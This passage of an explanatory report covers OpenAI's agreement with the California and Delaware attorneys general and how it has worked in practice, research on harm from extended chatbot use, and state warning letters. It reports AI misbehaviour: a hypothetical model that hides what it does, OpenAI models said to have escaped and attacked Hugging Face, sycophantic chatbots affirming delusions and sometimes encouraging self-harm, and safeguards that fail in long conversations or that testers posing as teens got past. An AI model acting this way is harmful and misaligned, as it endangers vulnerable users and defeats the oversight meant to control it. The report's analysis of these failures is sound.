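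The states get less warning of changes to the SSC. The Foundation must tell Bonta before a material change to the committee's authority, but there is no minimum number of days' notice (¶11). If the Foundation amends the contract behind the approval right, it only has to send him the amendment promptly (¶9), and he could receive it after the change takes effect.

### Example: a disputed model release

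Suppose OpenAI's staff find that a new model stays below every risk threshold, but outside testers report that it sometimes hides what it is doing. Management wants to release it on schedule. The table uses California's paragraph numbers.

| Stage | Who must act | What the states learn |
|---|---|---|
| Management proposes the release | The PBC's directors, if the question reaches them, consider only the mission (¶8). Kolter can attend and read their papers (¶10). | Nothing automatically |
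| The SSC reviews it | The committee can ask for more data, require safeguards or halt the release (¶¶9, 11). | Nothing automatically |
| The PBC resists | The Foundation enforces its contract or removes PBC directors (¶¶2, 9). | Nothing, unless the Foundation plans a material change to the committee's authority (¶11) |
| The next regular meeting | OpenAI's managers or Foundation directors answer the states' questions (¶18). | The dispute, if it is on the agenda or someone asks |
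| A state suspects a breach | The attorney general demands records and decides whether to sue. | Whatever the records contain |

If the committee approves the model, the states may not hear of the dispute until the next quarterly meeting, after the public has been using the model for weeks. A state that then went to court would have a difficult case. Delaware's judges defer to charities' boards, so Jennings would need evidence that the directors had considered revenue or had failed to look into the risk. Not For Private Gain urged both states to make the committee record its reasons in writing at the time of each decision, but the MOU does not require this.

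### Example: a proposed change of control

If a larger technology company offered to merge with the PBC and choose most of its directors, the PBC's board could negotiate without telling either state. But the merger would need the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would have to notify both states at least 21 days before giving it.

In California, the 21 days begin when the notice counts as filed. The notice must contain every material fact. If it reaches Bonta's office at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it counts as filed on the next business day. If the Foundation leaves out a required document, such as a side agreement with the buyer, the notice doesn't count as filed (¶20).

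During the 21-day notice period, Bonta can ask for more information and hire a financial adviser at the Foundation's expense. Meanwhile, the Foundation's directors must decide whether the merger advances the mission, since they owe their duty to the mission and the public (¶5). When the period ends, they can consent even if Bonta objects, so he would have to ask a judge to stop the merger.

Three weeks' notice is short, given that the states spent a year on the recapitalization. But OpenAI can't avoid the notice clause by arguing that it is a Delaware corporation, as it could have tried to do with California's 20-day rule on asset sales.

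### What happens if OpenAI breaks a term

The MOU has no schedule of fines and no stated consequence for a missed deadline. Any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco (¶24), where Bonta could ask for an injunction ordering OpenAI to comply. An injunction would work well for a specific duty, such as publishing a report, but would be harder to use for ¶8, because a judge would have to decide what the directors were thinking.

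Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and on nothing having changed that would have required it to update its information (¶22). He relied solely on what OpenAI told him and reserved all his rights (¶28). If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. But many investors have now bought shares in the new company, and a judge would probably be reluctant to undo the whole transaction.

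Paragraph 23 of the MOU preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so California could later sue OpenAI over how it tests models without first ending the agreement.

### What the critics won and lost

Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Some of OpenAI's critics partly agreed. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, saw two "silver linings": the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release. The nonprofit would have had neither under OpenAI's original plan of December 2024.

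Hedley and his co-authors also thought that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before. The states lost some reach because they supervise OpenAI mainly through the Foundation, which no longer manages the business. But they gained specific terms to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about those terms, whereas previously they had to decide to investigate.

The main objection is that when the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. A shared director who thinks the PBC is taking too many risks would therefore have to discipline a board they sit on. Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". CalMatters (2025) asked OpenAI how it would keep the Foundation independent and got no reply. The states'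 own remedy is modest. Shared directors must take annual training on their two sets of duties from the PBC's compliance chief and outside lawyers (¶21).

Todor Markov, another former employee, was more hopeful. He told Obsolete that the overlap matters less because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. He is right about the law, but they can enforce the duty only if they find out about a breach.

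The Foundation's financial stake could also influence its judgment. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits and gave the Foundation a 26 percent stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion. It also gave the Foundation a warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete argues that the caps would have been worth far more to the Foundation if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards rapid growth, so it could bias the SSC toward releasing models. Under ¶8, the committee must not consider that reward, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

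Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, is more pessimistic about corporate structure in general. Lévesque compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three choose money over mission when the two conflict. The best test of that claim for OpenAI is how it has applied the terms.

### The record after one year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with the 20 terms. It found OpenAI compliant with five and potentially noncompliant with three. It presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because it saw no public sign of a breach. It rated the remaining four as partly met, unclear or not yet due. The group is a critic of the deal, but any outsider would have trouble checking compliance because many of the documents are secret.

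The contract that gives the SSC its approval right is one of them. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so the public can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval. No public record confirms that Bonta received the contract, as ¶9 requires.

Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality. He said that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. However, Not For Private Gain could not find out when or why the committee asked for the delays, so they may have happened before the MOU.

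The committee's role in the most serious incident so far is unknown. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and continued testing after a partial fix. Decisions about how to respond concerned safety and security, so ¶8 applied to any that reached the directors. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" for this reason, but an accident doesn't prove that anyone put profit first. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether it told the committee about the early signs.

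The Foundation also appears to lack staff for this work. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone was employed to support the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with the committee's power over releases. The Foundation could demand staff under ¶13, but nine of the eleven directors who would make that decision also serve on the PBC's board.

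OpenAI met the deadline for a second director who serves only the Foundation. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The MOU refers to a "current" director (¶14), which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's board. Under Delaware's summary, the Foundation needs only two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

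Whether most PBC directors count as independent depends on who judges their outside ties. Under ¶15, independent directors cannot be employees or managers, and the PBC's own board judges whether any other relationship compromises their independence. Only Sam Altman fails the employment test. But Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of companies that buy its products. All six sat on the nine-member PBC board, so if each of these ties disqualified a director, independent directors would be a minority. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the MOU, when Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned shares in Cerebras.

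OpenAI has taken some steps on teenagers' safety, including a version of ChatGPT for teens in August 2026. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant" because Florida and several experts consider its protections inadequate. But ¶12 is so loose that OpenAI could comply fully and still have inadequate protections.

OpenAI had not published its first annual report by September 2026, and no public record of one has emerged since. The first year ended on 28 October. The MOU sets no exact due date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, but "at least annually" more naturally means within 12 months. No public record shows whether the quarterly and semiannual meetings have taken place.

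### The planned share offering

OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, which would add many new stockholders with a financial interest in fast growth. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement for the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. In September, Altman said the offering would not happen before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

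An offering would not end the MOU. The states would get 21 days' notice only if the offering also changed control of the PBC, its mission or the Foundation's Class N rights. The draft filing is still confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI plans any of these changes or whether the committee's approval right would continue unchanged.

Even if the Class N rights stay the same, new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary vote. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have cut its stake from 26 to about 22 percent. At that level, investors would need about 86 percent of the other shares to remove a director over the Foundation's objection, down from 90. If the stake fell to 10 percent, they would need 74 percent. The Foundation would still appoint every replacement, but a director who wanted to keep the job would have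 more reason to listen to investors.

The offering could also make OpenAI disclose more. The company must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and the statement would have to describe who controls the company. Ten state attorneys general have written to the SEC asking it to examine Altman's business dealings before the offering, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. They went to a federal regulator because only California and Delaware have their own terms to enforce.

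### What the two states have done since

Critics have pressed Bonta to use those terms. A May 2026 letter to him from *OpenAI Report Card* said that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, also wrote to him and called the unresolved conflicts of interest a potential liability for OpenAI's investors. No public record shows that Bonta has formally evaluated OpenAI's compliance with the MOU.

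Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November 2026 over model testing, but the reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, not breach of the MOU. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is true, the duty to provide timely information under ¶18 has not given California the information it wanted about the incidents.

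Delaware has also gone beyond meetings. In *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Delaware could use it to obtain non-public records, including any that show what the SSC knew before the attack. Jennings has not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking any condition in the Statement of No Objection.

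## What is known about harm from extended chatbot use

In their September 2025 letter to OpenAI's board, Bonta and Jennings cited deaths that followed extended chatbot use. Such deaths have become a main reason for attorneys general to act against AI companies, but it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in them. The evidence consists of individual cases, usage data that companies publish, and academic studies. A case can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what would have happened without it. Usage data can show how many people in distress talk to a chatbot. To measure an effect, researchers have to compare similar people who used chatbots differently, and few have done so.

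### The reported cases

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn families of dangers it knew about.

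OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The chat logs cited in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check how either side describes them. A product can make things worse for someone already at risk, but a history like the one OpenAI describes makes it harder to isolate ChatGPT's contribution.

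The same month that Raine's parents sued, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His estate's complaint also describes a divorce and a struggle with alcohol, and calls him "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT allegedly built.

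On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the son's estate proceed with its lawsuit. OpenAI had argued that it duplicated the one the mother's estate had brought in California state court. Seeborg thought the two differed enough to continue side by side, because ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other. He did not decide whether it had contributed to either. The state court has combined the mother's case with a dozen others against OpenAI.

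No public record shows a ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and families are still filing suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimates that another 0.15 percent, possibly overlapping with the first group, may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (fixed beliefs held despite contrary evidence). Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy.

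The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the number of users who showed signs of suicidal planning at 1.2 million, which is 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The figure includes people who showed these signs for any reason, many of whom would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT, so it does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. It also does not show how ChatGPT replied. Some of these users may have received a crisis line's number and called it.

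The figure is also uncertain as a count of people in distress, because detecting something rare produces many false alarms. If 500 out of a million users are in crisis, a detector that finds 80 percent of them will flag 400. If it also wrongly flags just 0.05 percent of everyone else, it adds about 500 people, so more than half of those it flags are not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and notes that its categories overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some cases more than once. The detector also misses people who hide their distress or whose delusions look like enthusiasm for a new idea.

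Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has published newer data on its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations. They found severe "reality distortion potential", the potential to lead the user to form false beliefs about the world, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because the study counted conversations rather than people and assessed the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

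Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe cases became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people had started submitting ratings. Several of them work for Anthropic, which controls the data, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Independent researchers have therefore asked both companies for anonymized records of conversations that went wrong.

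### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

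The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as compulsive use. They detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or conversation type on any of these, though they could have missed small effects because each of the three ways of talking had only about 327 people. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

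The trial was not designed to test whether heavy use makes people lonely, though news reports and advocates often cite this last finding as evidence that it does. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the daily task. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier. But people who were already becoming lonelier may also have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as a breakup, may have caused both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

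The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It ended before two changes to ChatGPT that feature in many later complaints. Fang and colleagues dated the first version of their paper 25 March 2025, and in April OpenAI gave ChatGPT a fuller memory of past chats and released an update that made it flatter users excessively.

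In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and received 4,076 replies to a survey. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. Most of the users they sampled treated ChatGPT as a tool, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, as it had been in the trial.

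Phang and colleagues also reported that people assigned to voice chatbots had better well-being than those who typed, after adjusting for how long each person used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it, and being assigned a voice chatbot may have influenced that choice, so the adjustment can undo the balance between the groups that randomization created. The later account by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effect of voice.

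### Loneliness over longer periods

Other randomized studies have compared chatbot use with other activities. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester university students. Each day for two weeks, one group texted a student they did not know, another chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the group that texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, but that is not evidence of harm.

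*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on participants' social health. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. Wanting more social connection predicted seeing the chatbot as humanlike, but loneliness did not.

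Longer-term evidence is less reassuring. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Both could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use might reinforce each other. But the result depends on the measure, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

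On average, a few weeks of chatbot use seem to have little effect on loneliness, and nobody has established the effect of a year's use. Averages are also a poor guide to rare, severe harm. If OpenAI's 0.07 percent figure applied to the 981 people in the four-week trial, the expected number showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would be less than one. A trial that size could therefore miss the kind of harm alleged in the Soelberg lawsuits.

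### Delusions

Researchers studying delusions among chatbot users have had to start with people who already report harm. Journalists often call the problem "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a review of the topic, notes that this is not a recognized diagnosis and that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it. Long before chatbots existed, people with psychosis often built the technology of their day into their delusions.

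*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusions. In 50 of these, the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Some people had lost jobs or relationships, and four reports from relatives or others described a suicide.

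About 32 percent of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 6 percent mentioned a psychotic disorder. People reporting on someone else probably left some diagnoses out, since only 9 percent of them mentioned one, compared with 55 percent of those reporting on themselves. The overall figures therefore don't establish that most of these people were well before they used a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues stress that they could not verify the reports and that their sample shows neither how common such harm is nor what caused it.

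Chat logs provide more direct evidence, because a reader can see what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers used another AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched those chosen by the majority of human reviewers about 78 percent of the time.

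More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they put agreement or flattery ahead of truth or the user's interests. About 21 percent presented the chatbot as having feelings or consciousness. The researchers checked every message flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed that 69 expressed them. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56 percent of these messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10 percent. They encouraged the user after a third of messages about violence toward others.

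These percentages describe a group that the researchers selected because something had gone wrong. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the rates in everyday conversations could be much lower. Some of the logs came from the Human Line Project, which also supplied Morrin's reports, so the two studies are not fully independent. Still, the logs prove that chatbots have affirmed delusions and failed people in crisis. A company could dispute this if the only evidence were users' memories.

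Moore and colleagues also cite a study of psychiatric records, which depend less on who contacts a support group. Olsen and colleagues searched a large collection of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Moore and colleagues also cite a trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. Chatbots can evidently help some people, but no one has measured whether they do more good than harm overall.

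### Teenagers

Attorneys general emphasize children, but there is less evidence about children than about adults. Only 13 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied involved someone under 18. None of the randomized studies described here focused on teenagers, and the year-long study followed adults.

Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, though the numbers depend heavily on the question. A 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that more than 70 percent of US teenagers have used chatbots for companionship and half do so regularly, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026). Another survey, which Moore and colleagues cite, found that 13 percent of US teenagers used generative AI for emotional support.

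Ortutay also describes a 2025 test in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behavior but then gave them detailed, personalized advice on drugs, extreme dieting and self-injury. The test showed that a determined teenager could get past the safeguards at the time, but not how many had done so or what happened to them.

### How a long conversation could cause harm

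Researchers have proposed several ways a chatbot could make a vulnerable person worse, of which sycophancy is the best documented. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model can learn to flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices. A company that relied on such ratings alone would be rewarding replies that could distort users' beliefs or choices.

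The effect can reinforce itself within a conversation. A user mentions a suspicion, such as that a neighbor is watching the house. The chatbot calls it perceptive and suggests what the neighbor might want, where a friend might have objected or changed the subject. The user takes this as outside confirmation and returns with a stronger version. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement, so the suspicion now looks like an established fact.

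OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, had made it too sycophantic. In Morrin's sample, most of the harms with a known starting date began between April and September of that year. This timing is consistent with the update causing harm, but only 86 reports gave a date, and chatbot use was already growing quickly.

Memory across chats could keep a false belief going, because ChatGPT can bring a user's suspicion about the neighbor into a new chat as background. Without memory, a user who asks about the neighbor again might get a more skeptical answer. Some of the people in Moore's study carried context over by hand, pasting a message into each new chat to bring back a chatbot personality they believed was conscious. So far, though, the main evidence against memory is that OpenAI expanded it in the same month as the sycophantic update.

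Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might, for example, correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but break its own rules after many more messages. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours, often because they are lonely or unwell, would then have the least protection.

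Moore and colleagues found that in longer conversations, chatbots claimed to be conscious much more often, and users and chatbots declared romantic interest much more often. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message. The researchers could not tell whether such messages kept people talking or people who were already absorbed were more likely to send them.

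Tests that use a single message miss harm that develops over a long conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) therefore tests models with a scripted conversation in which a simulated user becomes steadily more delusional and includes the AI in the delusion. Each reply can seem harmless on its own, even though the whole conversation shows someone losing touch with reality. An earlier study by Nicholls and colleagues found that the five models it tested behaved differently once a long conversation had built up.

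### What OpenAI has changed

By August 2025, OpenAI was already suggesting breaks during very long sessions. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and said ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying.

In October, OpenAI updated the model itself. Clinicians working with the company found that the updated model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, it followed OpenAI's rules 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations. The tests used deliberately hard cases, so the models failed more often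 than they would in ordinary use. But OpenAI chose those cases and wrote the rules, and the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced short safety summaries, which ChatGPT writes so that a warning sign in one chat can influence its replies in another. The company reported that safe responses improved by 39 percent in its tests on suicide and self-harm, and by 52 percent in its tests on harm to others.

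In August 2026, OpenAI combined several protections for minors in ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version restricts content about suicide and self-harm, blocks romantic and sexual chats, and includes break reminders. It also should not claim to have feelings.

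The protections depend on identifying teenagers correctly. The software looks at signals such as conversation topics, the hours when someone uses ChatGPT and the age of the account, according to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Teens añade protecciones y herramientas de estudio para menores* (2026). An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can prove their age with a photograph or an identity document, but a teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report the error.

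Parental controls have a similar weakness. The parent and teenager must both opt in, and either can disconnect the accounts later. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and may receive an alert in some high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations. This protects teenagers who want to ask about something private, but a parent may not notice a gradual change. A lawyer at Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the teen version a step in the right direction but warned parents about a "false sense of safety", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026).

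There is little independent evidence on whether OpenAI's models have improved. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but the researchers had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper on measuring such behavior, argues that tests should reflect long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which are missing from existing collections of ordinary chats. Even a good test would measure only the model's replies and not their effect on users. No independent study has yet shown that age prediction, parental controls, break reminders or the teen version reduce harm.

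### How the attorneys general's claims compare

Evidence supports Bonta and Jennings's statement that OpenAI's safeguards had fallen short. Ten days before their letter, OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and the chat logs later showed such failures. The two were also right that deaths had followed extended use, although that does not mean ChatGPT caused them.

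In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to technology companies demanding safeguards to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs", as quoted by Moore and colleagues. Researchers have documented these outputs thoroughly. It is plausible that they cause harm, because the proposed mechanisms fit both the chat logs and what psychiatrists know about delusions. But no study has measured how often this happens or how much worse it makes people who were already ill. A regulator can reasonably demand precautions before that research exists, especially when the possible harm includes death.

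Florida's claim that OpenAI misled parents about teenagers' safety depends less on proving that ChatGPT caused harm, because a state can compare what a company told parents with what it knew about its product. The watchdog test and OpenAI's admission are relevant to that comparison. But both date from 2025, and four-fifths of the conversations in Moore's study used GPT-4o. A state seeking a court order to change ChatGPT today would need evidence about the current models and the teen version. To prove that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death, lawyers would rely mainly on that person's chat logs and medical history.

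## Warning letters and subpoenas

To prove that a company misled the public or ignored a danger, an attorney general usually has to show what its staff knew, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files. An attorney general can force the company to hand it over with a subpoena, but not with a warning letter. However, attorneys general can send a letter within days, and dozens can sign the same one even though their states' laws differ. OpenAI has received several letters and several subpoenas since August 2025.

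### What a letter does in law

A warning letter has no legal force of its own, so an attorney general who wants to penalize a company must still prove in court that it violated a statute or some other legal duty. The letter can make that easier. Florida's consumer protection statute, for example, reserves civil penalties for willful violations, in which the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that kept selling a product unchanged after a detailed warning will struggle to argue that it didn't know. But the letter is evidence only that someone raised a problem. The state must still prove that the problem was real and that the company's product had it, so a warning to a whole industry is weaker evidence than one about a particular product.

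A warning letter can also trigger a duty to preserve evidence. American courts expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a company that has received a letter threatening one will find it hard to deny that it foresaw the suit. If the company loses or destroys those records, which lawyers call spoliation, a judge may fine it or let a jury assume that the records would have hurt its case, depending on how the loss happened.

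### The 2025 letters on chatbots

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the AI industry about children's safety. The attorneys general of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led the group (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025). The group demanded that companies adopt policies with guardrails against sexualizing children (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*).

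The attorneys general argued that companies are the first line of defense because they see data about users' conversations immediately. They also argued that companies have a legal obligation to children "as consumers", according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. The phrase "as consumers" points to the consumer protection statutes. The attorneys general admitted that regulators had been too slow to deal with social media, and ended with a warning quoted by 404 Media (2025): "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

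Eleven days later, Bonta and Jennings sent OpenAI's board their own letter about children. It carried more weight because they were still reviewing the company's restructuring.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general sent another letter on 9 December (Attorneys General, 2025). It addressed 13 companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, xAI, Perplexity AI, Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika. The count includes Replika, a companion chatbot, separately from its maker, Luka. Jennings signed the letter, but Bonta did not.

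This letter was much more detailed. The attorneys general objected to sycophantic and "delusional" outputs, and listed the laws that a chatbot might break. These laws require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. Some states have extra rules, such as Maryland's ban on encouraging children to act against their own interests. The attorneys general also warned that developers might be accountable if a chatbot encouraged someone to commit a crime, which is itself a crime in many states.

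The letter's evidence was uneven. Most of its examples of harmful conversations with children came from one advocacy group's report on Character.AI, the companion chatbot made by Character Technologies. That company could hardly deny having notice afterward, but Apple or Microsoft could reply that the report described another company's product. The attorneys general also stated as fact that generative AI had seriously harmed people, including some with no earlier vulnerability, which was a stronger claim than the research supported. They made a better case when they cited OpenAI's own May 2025 account of how an update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, because a company's published admission is better evidence of what it knew than a regulator's letter.

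The attorneys general asked for 16 safeguards. The table groups them by aim, with their numbers from the letter.

| Aim | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Test products and withdraw unsafe ones | Run safety tests before release (2); recall products whose dangerous outputs it cannot stop (3) |
| Organize the company for safety | Write policies on sycophancy and train the people who rate replies (1); write policies against manipulative outputs (5); separate revenue from safety decisions (6); name responsible executives and judge staff partly on safety (7); protect staff who raise concerns (13) |
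| Open the company to outsiders | Allow independent audits and pre-release evaluations (8); publish incident logs and response times (9); report on training data and likely weaknesses (11); release test results before launch (12) |
| Inform users | Show a permanent warning on the chat screen (4); notify people exposed to potentially harmful outputs (10) |
| Protect children and people in danger | Block unlawful outputs to children's accounts (14); publish a protocol for alerting parents, police or clinicians (15); fit conversations to the user's age (16) |

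Safeguard 6 was close to a rule OpenAI had accepted six weeks earlier, which required its directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. Safeguard 8 would have been a bigger change because it would have let outside researchers publish their findings without the company's approval.

Other requests would be hard to follow literally. The attorneys general defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including any in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Ordinary factual mistakes fit that definition, so under safeguard 10 a company would have to notify users of every potentially harmful mistake its chatbot made. A company can recall a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but not a model that people have already downloaded.

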